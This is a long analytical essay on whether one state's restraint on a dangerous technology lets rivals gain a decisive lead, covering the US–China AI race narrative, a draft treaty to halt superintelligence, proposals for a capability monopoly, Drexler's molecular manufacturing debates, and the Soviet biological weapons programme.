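All these arguments assume the other side is trying to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks this is largely untrue of China. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

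Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people in the AI industry have cited competition with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

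China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to.

The China story could be true even if it serves the people who tell it. Companies also use it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes. His reading is less reassuring than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. He quotes Xi urging officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and he reports that China dropped a blanket licensing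 requirement from its 2023 rules.

Reynolds's argument requires only that other states continue developing AI. If China wants AI for its factories, it will still train more capable models, and those models will also have military uses. So even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, other states could still overtake one that stopped, though China would be less likely to respond to an American slowdown with an all-out sprint for a decisive weapon.

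It also means American haste could create the race. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

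### What a rule achieves if capabilities spread within months

If capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri says, a state loses little by holding back, but it may not gain much either. Suppose an American company builds a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and a law requires three months of tests and repairs before release. A Chinese company releases a similar model without safeguards eight months after the American one was ready. The law has kept a dangerous version from the public for eight months, after which anyone can get one. If the Chinese company was copying the American model, the three-month delay holds it up too, and the protection lasts eleven months.

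Abiri accepts part of this, writing that unilateral approaches to biological risks are "likely to prove inadequate" and that only cooperation between states can reduce the danger effectively. His article is therefore more convincing as a case against scrapping rules than as a case that one country's rules are enough.

Supporters of regulating first argue that eight months is long enough for useful steps such as repairing software or preparing to screen DNA orders, provided that tests reveal what the model can do and the government acts on the results. They also argue that rules prevent accidents in a country's own laboratories, a benefit that does not depend on what a rival does eight months later.

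Rendall and colleagues argue that safety work by one state can protect others. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They add that if one state solves the control problem and shares the solution, others are likely to adopt it.

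The precedent fits best where the safety method does not make the weapon more powerful, as with a lock on a warhead. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army, so governments will be slower to share it. Sharing safety methods also does not protect against a state that keeps perfect control of its AI and uses it to attack.

The most cautious proposal is *Radical Optionality* by Winter and Bullock (2026). They agree with opponents of regulation that if liberal democracies restricted AI research, it would "almost certainly" continue in authoritarian states, so restriction might not make a catastrophe less likely. They reject a moratorium and a licensing system like the one for new drugs. But they think that governments will eventually have to regulate AI if it becomes as powerful as many expect, and that hiring experts, setting up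 secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years. They want governments to start now and spend almost without limit, since taxpayers would bear the cost and the burden on AI companies would be negligible.

This avoids the problem of delay while the government is only preparing, but the problem returns when the government uses its new powers to slow its own companies and a rival has not slowed down.

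## Two proposed remedies: binding every state, or choosing who holds the capability

A state that fears losing its lead by holding back could try to make its rival hold back too. Joy and the supporters of an AI treaty want every state to hold back. Or the state could give up on equal restraint and try to ensure that someone trustworthy gets the capability first and keeps it from everyone else. Drexler, Amodei and several others favor this approach, with one state, alliance or international body holding the capability.

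### Joy's relinquishment by agreement

Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Their products could also copy themselves, so a single release might be enough.

Joy rejected the idea of relying on defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would work like an immune system, protecting living things from dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield might attack living things itself, as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. If he is right about defences in general, a state loses little protection by giving up the research, and Reynolds's worry about missing countermeasures mostly no longer applies. But Joy extends the point to genetic engineering in only a couple of sentences, without discussing vaccines or any other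 particular defence.

He wanted humanity to agree on what to give up and verify that everyone had done so, building on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to look at computer networks as well as buildings. Most of the work would be commercial, so companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they let inspectors in. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them.

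The treaty he relied on most, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is a poor model for this. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that it has no verification provisions. Its members did not believe they could check compliance, but they signed anyway because they did not think a violation would critically threaten their security.

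Joy's favourite precedent also supports unilateral restraint. He praised the United States for abandoning biological weapons alone and without preconditions. The Americans reasoned that the weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would eventually arm rogue states and terrorists. This gives a state a reason to stop whatever others do, but only if rivals would otherwise copy its work. Stopping does not protect the state from a rival that can do the research itself.

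### Gubrud's international security system

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that no state was likely to gain a decisive lead in molecular manufacturing, because being first by a few years would be very expensive and catching up would cost much less. He instead expected several powers to reach the technology at about the same time, and feared what would happen when they confronted one another.

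He reasoned that self-copying factories might double in number about every fifteen minutes. A state that started an hour before its rival would then be four doublings ahead, with sixteen times the forces. Each side would therefore want to start first, and in a crisis to strike first. He thought advanced AI could cause the same instability without nanotechnology, by running factories and armies that no longer needed people.

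Gubrud wanted states to agree not to build huge arsenals or prepare factories for them, and to let one another monitor this on their own territory, but he did not propose to stop the research. Limiting arsenals rather than research partly avoids Drexler's objection that inspectors would have nothing to look for, because a mass of weapons is easier to see than a laboratory. Gubrud would have started with a treaty against weapons in space, further nuclear disarmament and a settlement over who owns the resources of the oceans and space. He thought states would eventually need "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". They would keep their own local laws, since he thought a world government could become a tyranny.

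He wanted the system in place before the technology arrived, because a serious crisis would probably drive states out of a weak agreement. But he saw that only public fear of war creates pressure for arms control, and that this fear is weakest in peacetime, when agreement would be easiest. Even with his proposed monitoring, inspectors might give other states only a few hours' warning if one state could build up its forces in a day, as he thought possible.

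### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The idea of a universal halt has returned with AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026). On its own, it would be the kind of one-country ban that Reynolds warned about. But Sanders also wants a treaty. In a post the same month, he urged Trump to negotiate a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence with Xi, as Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated over nuclear arms (Sanders, 2026).

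The post does not set out terms, but a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does. The institute is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that partial restraint fails. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

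Their draft measures the training of an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers call FLOP. The main terms are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list. Smaller training is free of these rules.
- Companies may go on using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.
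- Anyone with computing power greater than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Members must stop research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty impossible to verify.
- The United States and China form the first executive council. It acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.
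- Countries outside the treaty may not have the AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much computing as the draft allows.

The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to slow cheating. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, the same model would need a ninth of the computing, and the sixteen chips could train it in under three months. They would therefore, reluctantly, restrict research as well as chips. They think inspectors could enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people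 have the necessary skills.

They would keep the halt until people learned how to make a superintelligence safe, which might take decades. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that governments could misuse the powers it gave them to track chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could agree with all their reasoning about verification and still reject the treaty.

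### What happens if one state refuses

Joy names no penalty for a state that refuses to relinquish a technology. He may have been wary of penalties, since he mentions the view that a demand for sanctions helped to doom the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But relinquishment without a penalty leaves the state that refuses with the monopoly that Reynolds feared. Gubrud relies on the will of states to cooperate and says that if it exists "there is much that can be done", but he does not explain how the others should deal with a government that lacks it.

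Scher and colleagues give a much more definite answer. Under their draft, members would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and then use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. Every member would have to help with such measures or at least not obstruct them. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has kept the number of nuclear states down but did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has lived with those exceptions, but under the draft even one superintelligence anywhere would be unacceptable.

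These measures could work against a small or medium-sized country, because it would need thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily join as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

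The plan is much weaker if the state that refuses is the United States or China. Either could veto the council's response, so the other would have to act alone, at the risk of war, or restart its own programme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The treaty would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that broke out might move quickly. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it.

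Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would sign such an agreement. They find no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the powers gave up biological weapons, for example, they had nuclear weapons, which served them better. Before signing, a government would ask how soon it could detect cheating, how soon the cheat could succeed and whether anyone could intervene in between. It would also ask where it would stand if the agreement collapsed, especially if it had given up a lead.

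They also object that a cap keeps competitors close together, so if the agreement fails, several countries may be on the verge of a breakthrough at once, all with reason to cheat or skimp on safety. Without a cap, one country might pull so far ahead that the others stop trying.

Supporters of a halt can reply that no earlier weapon threatened to destroy its owner. A government that believed superintelligence would do so would have no reason to build it, even in secret, and the lack of a precedent would matter less. The treaty therefore depends on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. By September 2026 the signs were mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top agenda item for a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, because of concern about catastrophic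 risks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* expected it to be low on the list, and quoted a military scholar in Singapore, Chang Jun Yan, who thought a deal "next to impossible".

### Giving the capability to a chosen holder

Drexler wanted the democracies to hold the capability. Later proposals differ on who should hold it and on what everyone else should get in return.

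The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, proposed a single international programme to develop molecular manufacturing. Its co-founder, Treder, rejected the alternatives in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005). He thought relinquishing the technology was probably impossible, because China, Europe and Japan all had thriving programmes and the supporting technologies were improving everywhere. It would also mean forgoing or delaying clean water, cheap energy and better medicine.

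But he thought letting development take its own course would be catastrophic. Countries that could make everything they needed would no longer depend on trade, so they would have less reason to keep the peace. They could test new weapons cheaply and then produce them in huge numbers overnight, so nobody would know how strong a neighbour was about to become.

A single programme would give the world one project to supervise instead of many. Treder's objection to a ban also applies here, since a country that could hide research under a ban could also hide it under the programme. But when a secret project came to light, the programme's members would already have the technology and could have begun building defences. The programme therefore addresses Reynolds's main worry better than a ban does.

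A state can also try to keep a capability to itself without other states' agreement. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland report, call this "unilateral access denial". They define it as trying to maintain American technological monopolies, either across world markets or against rival powers with different security aims. They distinguish it from three other approaches. States can share technology with allies to outmatch adversaries, agree with other suppliers on which buyers to refuse, or practice cooperative management, in which countries trade the technology freely but agree on acceptable uses and ways to check them.

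Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, developing quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that as more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would find it better to take the offer than to compete. Scher and colleagues class this essay, like Aschenbrenner's plan, as a proposal to race ahead while slowing opponents.

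By September 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on pacing development. According to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, without waiting for its competitors. But Common Dreams reported that he told CBS News the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China would not honour a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if the coalition builds a lead so that it can then proceed cautiously, as Drexler had wanted.

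Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the most complete monopoly, in which only one international body could build the most powerful AI. They take the idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for an international agency to control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. The report concluded that inspection alone could never work, because states would argue endlessly over which nuclear work was peaceful. For AI, the body might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. Countries could still write code and analyse data, but none could build the most powerful systems without the body.

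Protecting a monopoly would require less intrusive monitoring than enforcing a cap. Inspectors would only need to make sure that nobody outside has too many chips, rather than find out what each large group of chips is doing. If large AI projects keep their advantage over small ones, the body's head start might also discourage outsiders from competing.

But better algorithms would weaken this monopoly, just as they would weaken a halt, by reducing the number of chips an outsider needs. If even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, staying ahead would not be enough, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that some form of global verification would be necessary. They think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a system of verified limits or a club like the one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would work best.

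### Who would trust the holder

Countries shut out by a monopoly have good reason to build the technology themselves. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed American attempts to control dangerous technologies during and after the Cold War. They found that denying determined countries access slowed them but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop their own industries. They call denial "a stopgap solution at best". They also found that cooperative controls on nuclear technology were weaker than some people wanted but more stable.

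Drexler or Amodei could answer that they need only a stopgap, provided the leader uses the time well. That is a fair reply to the finding about speed, but it does not address the excluded country's resentment, which matters if the leader later needs that country to accept common safety rules. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Common Dreams, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power". A rival government would probably say this about any American lead, and a leader with good intentions cannot make them visible from outside.

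Excluded countries may also race or attack. Gubrud thought a decisive lead in nanotechnology very unlikely, but he considered the fear of one the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. If he is right, a coalition that announces a plan for military superiority may provoke an arms race even if it could never win.

Amodei's offer to share the benefits gives outsiders a reason to cooperate, but they would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise. Once the coalition had overwhelming superiority, nobody could force it to do so, and a later government in a leading member state might not want to. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the United States showed restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons, but see no reason to expect the same of whoever first builds transformative AI.

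An international body would look less partisan, but it would concentrate the same power. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that it might seize power, or that a group of states might capture it and exclude the others. They expect poorer countries to hesitate before trusting richer ones with such a body. One safeguard is to require several digital keys for each large training run, so that all the major powers would have to consent. Another is to put the data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike. These safeguards might reassure the United States and China about each other, but they offer little to a country that has neither a key nor the missiles. A power that can stop the body's work can also threaten to stop it to win other concessions.

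The draft treaty to halt superintelligence has a version of the same problem. Only its members could run large numbers of AI chips, and the United States and China alone would decide the rules at first. Other countries might see this as an exclusive arrangement between two powers. Scher and colleagues also suggest that members might lift the halt once there was a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A country that joined a treaty against building superintelligence could therefore find, decades later, that it had helped prepare an international monopoly. Before signing, it would want to know who would run that monopoly.

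## Whether the capability can be reached at all: nanotechnology

Drexler and Reynolds built their argument around molecular manufacturing, which still does not exist. It is therefore a good test of whether someone can reach the capability, which is the first step of their argument.

### What Drexler proposed and what companies sell

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they happen to collide. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. He later put these machines inside a "nanofactory", a desktop device in which conveyors and positioning tools would join molecules into small parts and small parts into large ones. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports his calculations that such systems could build a one-kilogram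 object in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, and could double their own productive capacity in the same time, so that one factory would become more than 250 in a day.

The military worry comes from this speed. GiveWell guessed that the most dangerous products would include new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium, which a state could make cheaply with very little industry.

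The public worried more about "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines escape, outcompete living things and consume the planet's resources. Drexler thinks this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines on purpose. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he wishes he had described a bulky machine more like a desktop printer. He thinks the chief danger is that competing states and groups would deliberately misuse the technology, which is also the danger that matters for Reynolds's argument.

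The nanotechnology now on sale relies on nanomaterials, which have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, a size at which many substances behave differently than they do in bulk. In 2004 The New Atlantis listed semiconductors, sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers among the products using simple nanotechnology. No machine builds these products molecule by molecule, so a country could lead the world in nanomaterials and still lack the capability that Reynolds feared.

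### How molecular manufacturing lost its place in American policy

No state banned nanotechnology, although some critics called for a moratorium. The American government spent heavily on it, but very little went to Drexler's version, molecular manufacturing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federally funded research since 2000. According to the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, none of the billions went directly to molecular manufacturing, and none of the two dozen talks at the Initiative's 2003 conference discussed it. The institute was campaigning for a change of policy, but in 2015 GiveWell, which was not, also found no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing.

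*Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) reported that few experimenters in chemistry, physics or materials science accepted the idea, even before the Initiative existed. At a conference the previous autumn, Drexler joked that the government had never turned him down for a grant because he had never applied for one. Official refusals therefore do not fully explain the neglect.

*The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995), a RAND Corporation study, suggested a careful assessment of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, partly to prevent "technological surprises from foreign players". In 2003 Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, asked the House Science Committee for a feasibility study, and the House bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, ordered one. The study was to seek a consensus on whether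 molecular manufacturing was possible and, if it was, estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

The House passed the nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Members worried about falling behind Japan, South Korea and Europe. Mike Honda, one of the bill's two main sponsors, said that the United States "must be first across the finish line", referring to competition for a market that might be worth $1 trillion by 2015.

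In September a Senate committee reported its own version, without a study of molecular manufacturing. In December the bill became law as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. The New Atlantis, which wanted the original study restored, complained that the new one was useless because scientists had already achieved self-assembly.

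The magazine also reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. This shows that the industry wanted Drexler's idea out of the law. It is less clear whether the lobbying decided the outcome, since the House and Senate had to reconcile different texts anyway.

The Act's research provisions do not forbid agencies from funding molecular manufacturing. Congress declined to ask whether anyone could build the technology, but it kept a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards. In practice, the government left the work legal but did not fund it, while generously funding related fields.

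### Drexler against Smalley

Two days before the Act became law, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading supporter of federal nanotechnology research. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they held.

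Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) do precise chemistry without them. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring reactive molecules together in the right position.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but said that they work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that careful positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley thought this far too simple, because many atoms have to shift along a particular path during a reaction. He expected that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product, and he had seen no convincing argument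 that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. Foresight cites research from 1984 showing that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and some can act on vapours without any liquid. His argument about fingers also fails against a design that has none. His doubt about the short list is harder to answer. Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle had calculated how a tool might place a carbon atom on a diamond surface, but one calculated reaction doesn't show that a factory would work.

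Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, writes that Smalley also thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". He had used the same phrase in 1986 to argue against giving up the technology, and he was now using it to ask for a research programme. Unless it requires evidence that a weapon is possible, this argument could justify spending on any weapon someone can imagine. However, Drexler also asked for an independent scientific review.

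### The 2006 review

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, dealt fairly quickly with the question Congress had asked, concluding that self-assembly works for making materials and simple devices. The council's committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

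Simple self-assembly could not do this, because it cannot correct errors. If one in every 10,000 joinings of parts went wrong, about 37% of products with 10,000 parts would be flawless, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 100,000 parts. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by removing bad components or by restricting how parts can move.

Drexler's proposed systems would also have to control errors, and the committee found it hard to judge whether they could. His arguments used accepted science, but many of his key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. The tools needed to build his structures did not exist, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's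 1903 study of space travel by rocket and with then-current studies of space elevators. Engineers have since built rockets that reach space but no space elevator, so the comparison does not settle whether Drexler's systems can be built.

The committee did report progress towards atomic precision. In 2004 scientists working with an Australian project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. If the smallest features in chip manufacturing kept halving about every five years, factories would work at the scale of atoms in about forty years. But this method draws patterns on a surface, and Drexler wanted to build whole objects.

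The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute welcomed this as better than earlier reports from Washington, but no large programme followed in the next decade. In 2015, when the federal nanotechnology budget was more than $1.5 billion, GiveWell found some relevant work, though its aims were nearer-term and more modest. Foresight's entire revenue in 2013 was about $814,000.

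### Whether another state built it

Other states had military reasons to pursue nanotechnology. *Nanoweapons* (2017), a paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, names ten countries that were publicly investing in nanotechnology for military purposes, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Most of the uses it lists are improvements to familiar equipment, such as better sensors, lighter firearms and more destructive munitions. It also cites a 2016 handbook on the law of war, which found that no weapons derived from nanotechnology seemed to be in production yet.

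None of this suggests that any state has tried to build nanofactories, let alone succeeded. Military research is mostly secret, so a hidden programme is possible. The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought a sudden leap was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

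In 2015 researchers were working on two possible routes. One uses biological molecules, as in DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a chosen shape. The other uses scanning probe microscopes, which can pick up and move single atoms. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement about the route. The other three specialists interviewed expected it to take longer. More than a decade later, nobody has built a nanofactory.

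### Why no monopoly appeared

The United States largely neglected molecular manufacturing from the start of its National Nanotechnology Initiative until at least 2015, and no rival gained a monopoly. This is only weak evidence against Reynolds and Drexler, because the technology may have been out of reach. Richard Jones, a physicist whom GiveWell interviewed, thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology is feasible and how to build it.

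If Jones is right, the nanotechnology case is not evidence of what rivals do when one state gives up something they could have. If Drexler is right, other states passed up the chance of a decisive weapon for years, which would count against the claim that states carry on when a rival stops.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of nanofactories settles little. Suppose someone in 2003 saw a 30% chance that a determined state could build them by now and, independently, a 50% chance that some state would try hard enough. That person would have put the chance of a rival succeeding at 15%. Seeing no success should lower the first figure to about 18% and the second to about 41%. The lack of success is therefore stronger evidence about whether a state could build nanofactories than about whether rivals would try.

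The United States also did not pass the kind of ban Reynolds warned against, so it gave rivals no sign that the work was worth hiding and pushed nobody to work in secret. It kept training chemists and buying instruments in neighbouring fields, which would have helped it to catch up if a rival had made a breakthrough. A ban broad enough to cover those fields would have removed that advantage.

The nanotechnology case does count against treating the argument as urgent before anyone knows the capability is possible. Drexler warned of unilateral disarmament in 2003, and the United States has largely ignored him for more than two decades without visible harm so far. The experiments that the National Research Council recommended would have been an inexpensive way to find out whether his warning deserved more attention. Nobody needs such experiments for nuclear weapons or powerful AI models, which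 already exist.

### Rules on nanomaterials

The nanotechnology rules that governments did discuss and write mostly concerned toxicity. Some materials that are harmless in larger pieces are toxic as nanoparticles, and nanoparticles can pass through cell walls and from the blood into the brain. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, because existing British rules did not require fresh tests.

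Countries have regulated nanoparticles in sunscreen and other cosmetics differently. American regulators reviewed the immediate effects of titanium dioxide nanoparticles on sunscreen users, but not the effects on aquatic life when the sunscreen washes off. Australia's regulator approved such sunscreens without requiring labels to disclose the nanoparticles. The European Union has required cosmetics companies since 2013 to identify nano-sized ingredients on the packaging.

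This unequal regulation could lead to some displacement, but as with steel, the stricter country could still import the product. A country that leads in sunscreen gains no power over others. Military uses could be different, but Article 36 found that the public debate about the risks of nanomaterials had largely ignored those uses.

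## Whether rivals carry on when one state stops: Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the case that comes closest to the outcome Reynolds feared. Unlike molecular manufacturing, biological weapons already existed when one state gave them up. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to develop and produce them. This was a renunciation, a state's public decision to give up a weapon it has or could build. About two years later the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which it hid for most of the next two decades.

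### What the two sides did

The United States ended its biological weapons program without waiting for a treaty. By 1972 it had destroyed its stocks and was converting its laboratories and factories to other uses. Britain had already given up its own weapons and proposed a treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

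At the end of 1971, while diplomats were settling the treaty, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved the expansion. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists. Leitenberg summarised the findings for the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the factories were kept ready for mobilisation and, once ordered to start, could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. By 1990 Soviet scientists had proof-tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them.

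Before 1972, Soviet scientists exposed microbes to chemicals or radiation and kept the deadliest mutants. Afterwards they used genetic engineering to try to make strains that would resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape detection.

Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and research enterprise. Its institutes told most of their own staff a different cover story, that the work was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know about the offensive work, according to Leitenberg's slides for his research centre at the University of Maryland, CISSM (2013). Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that anyone but a child would have understood.

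### A treaty without inspectors

The convention bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Soviet Union often ran its offensive and defensive programmes in the same institutes, so even a visitor with full access might have struggled to tell them apart.

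The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had included a ban on weapons research and a right to inspect sites. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both in negotiating the final text, so nobody visited Soviet sites to check compliance. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. The party newspaper, Pravda, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the two articles that contain its main duties.

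There is some evidence that inspections would have made a difference. Politburo papers show that Soviet leaders were discussing the programme by November 1986. In his slides, Leitenberg attributes these discussions to the negotiations for a separate treaty on chemical weapons, which was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The leaders planned to destroy the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons within about 18 months. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, while advanced research continued. The prospect of inspections therefore threatened the stockpiles, which are hard to explain to inspectors, much more than the research.

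After the Cold War, governments tried to add verification to the treaty. They studied possible methods for four years, then negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected it. Leitenberg considers the rejection a serious mistake, because the Soviet Union had cheated successfully for 18 years on a treaty without verification.

### Why the Soviet leaders went on

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928, fifteen years before the United States, after typhus and other diseases had devastated Russian armies. Its interest in them therefore did not depend on an American programme. Soviet leaders were deciding whether to end or expand an existing programme, which had laboratories, a general staff directorate and people whose careers depended on it.

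But the programme was "treading water" in the late 1960s, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Domaradskij claimed that the military considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics until 1964.

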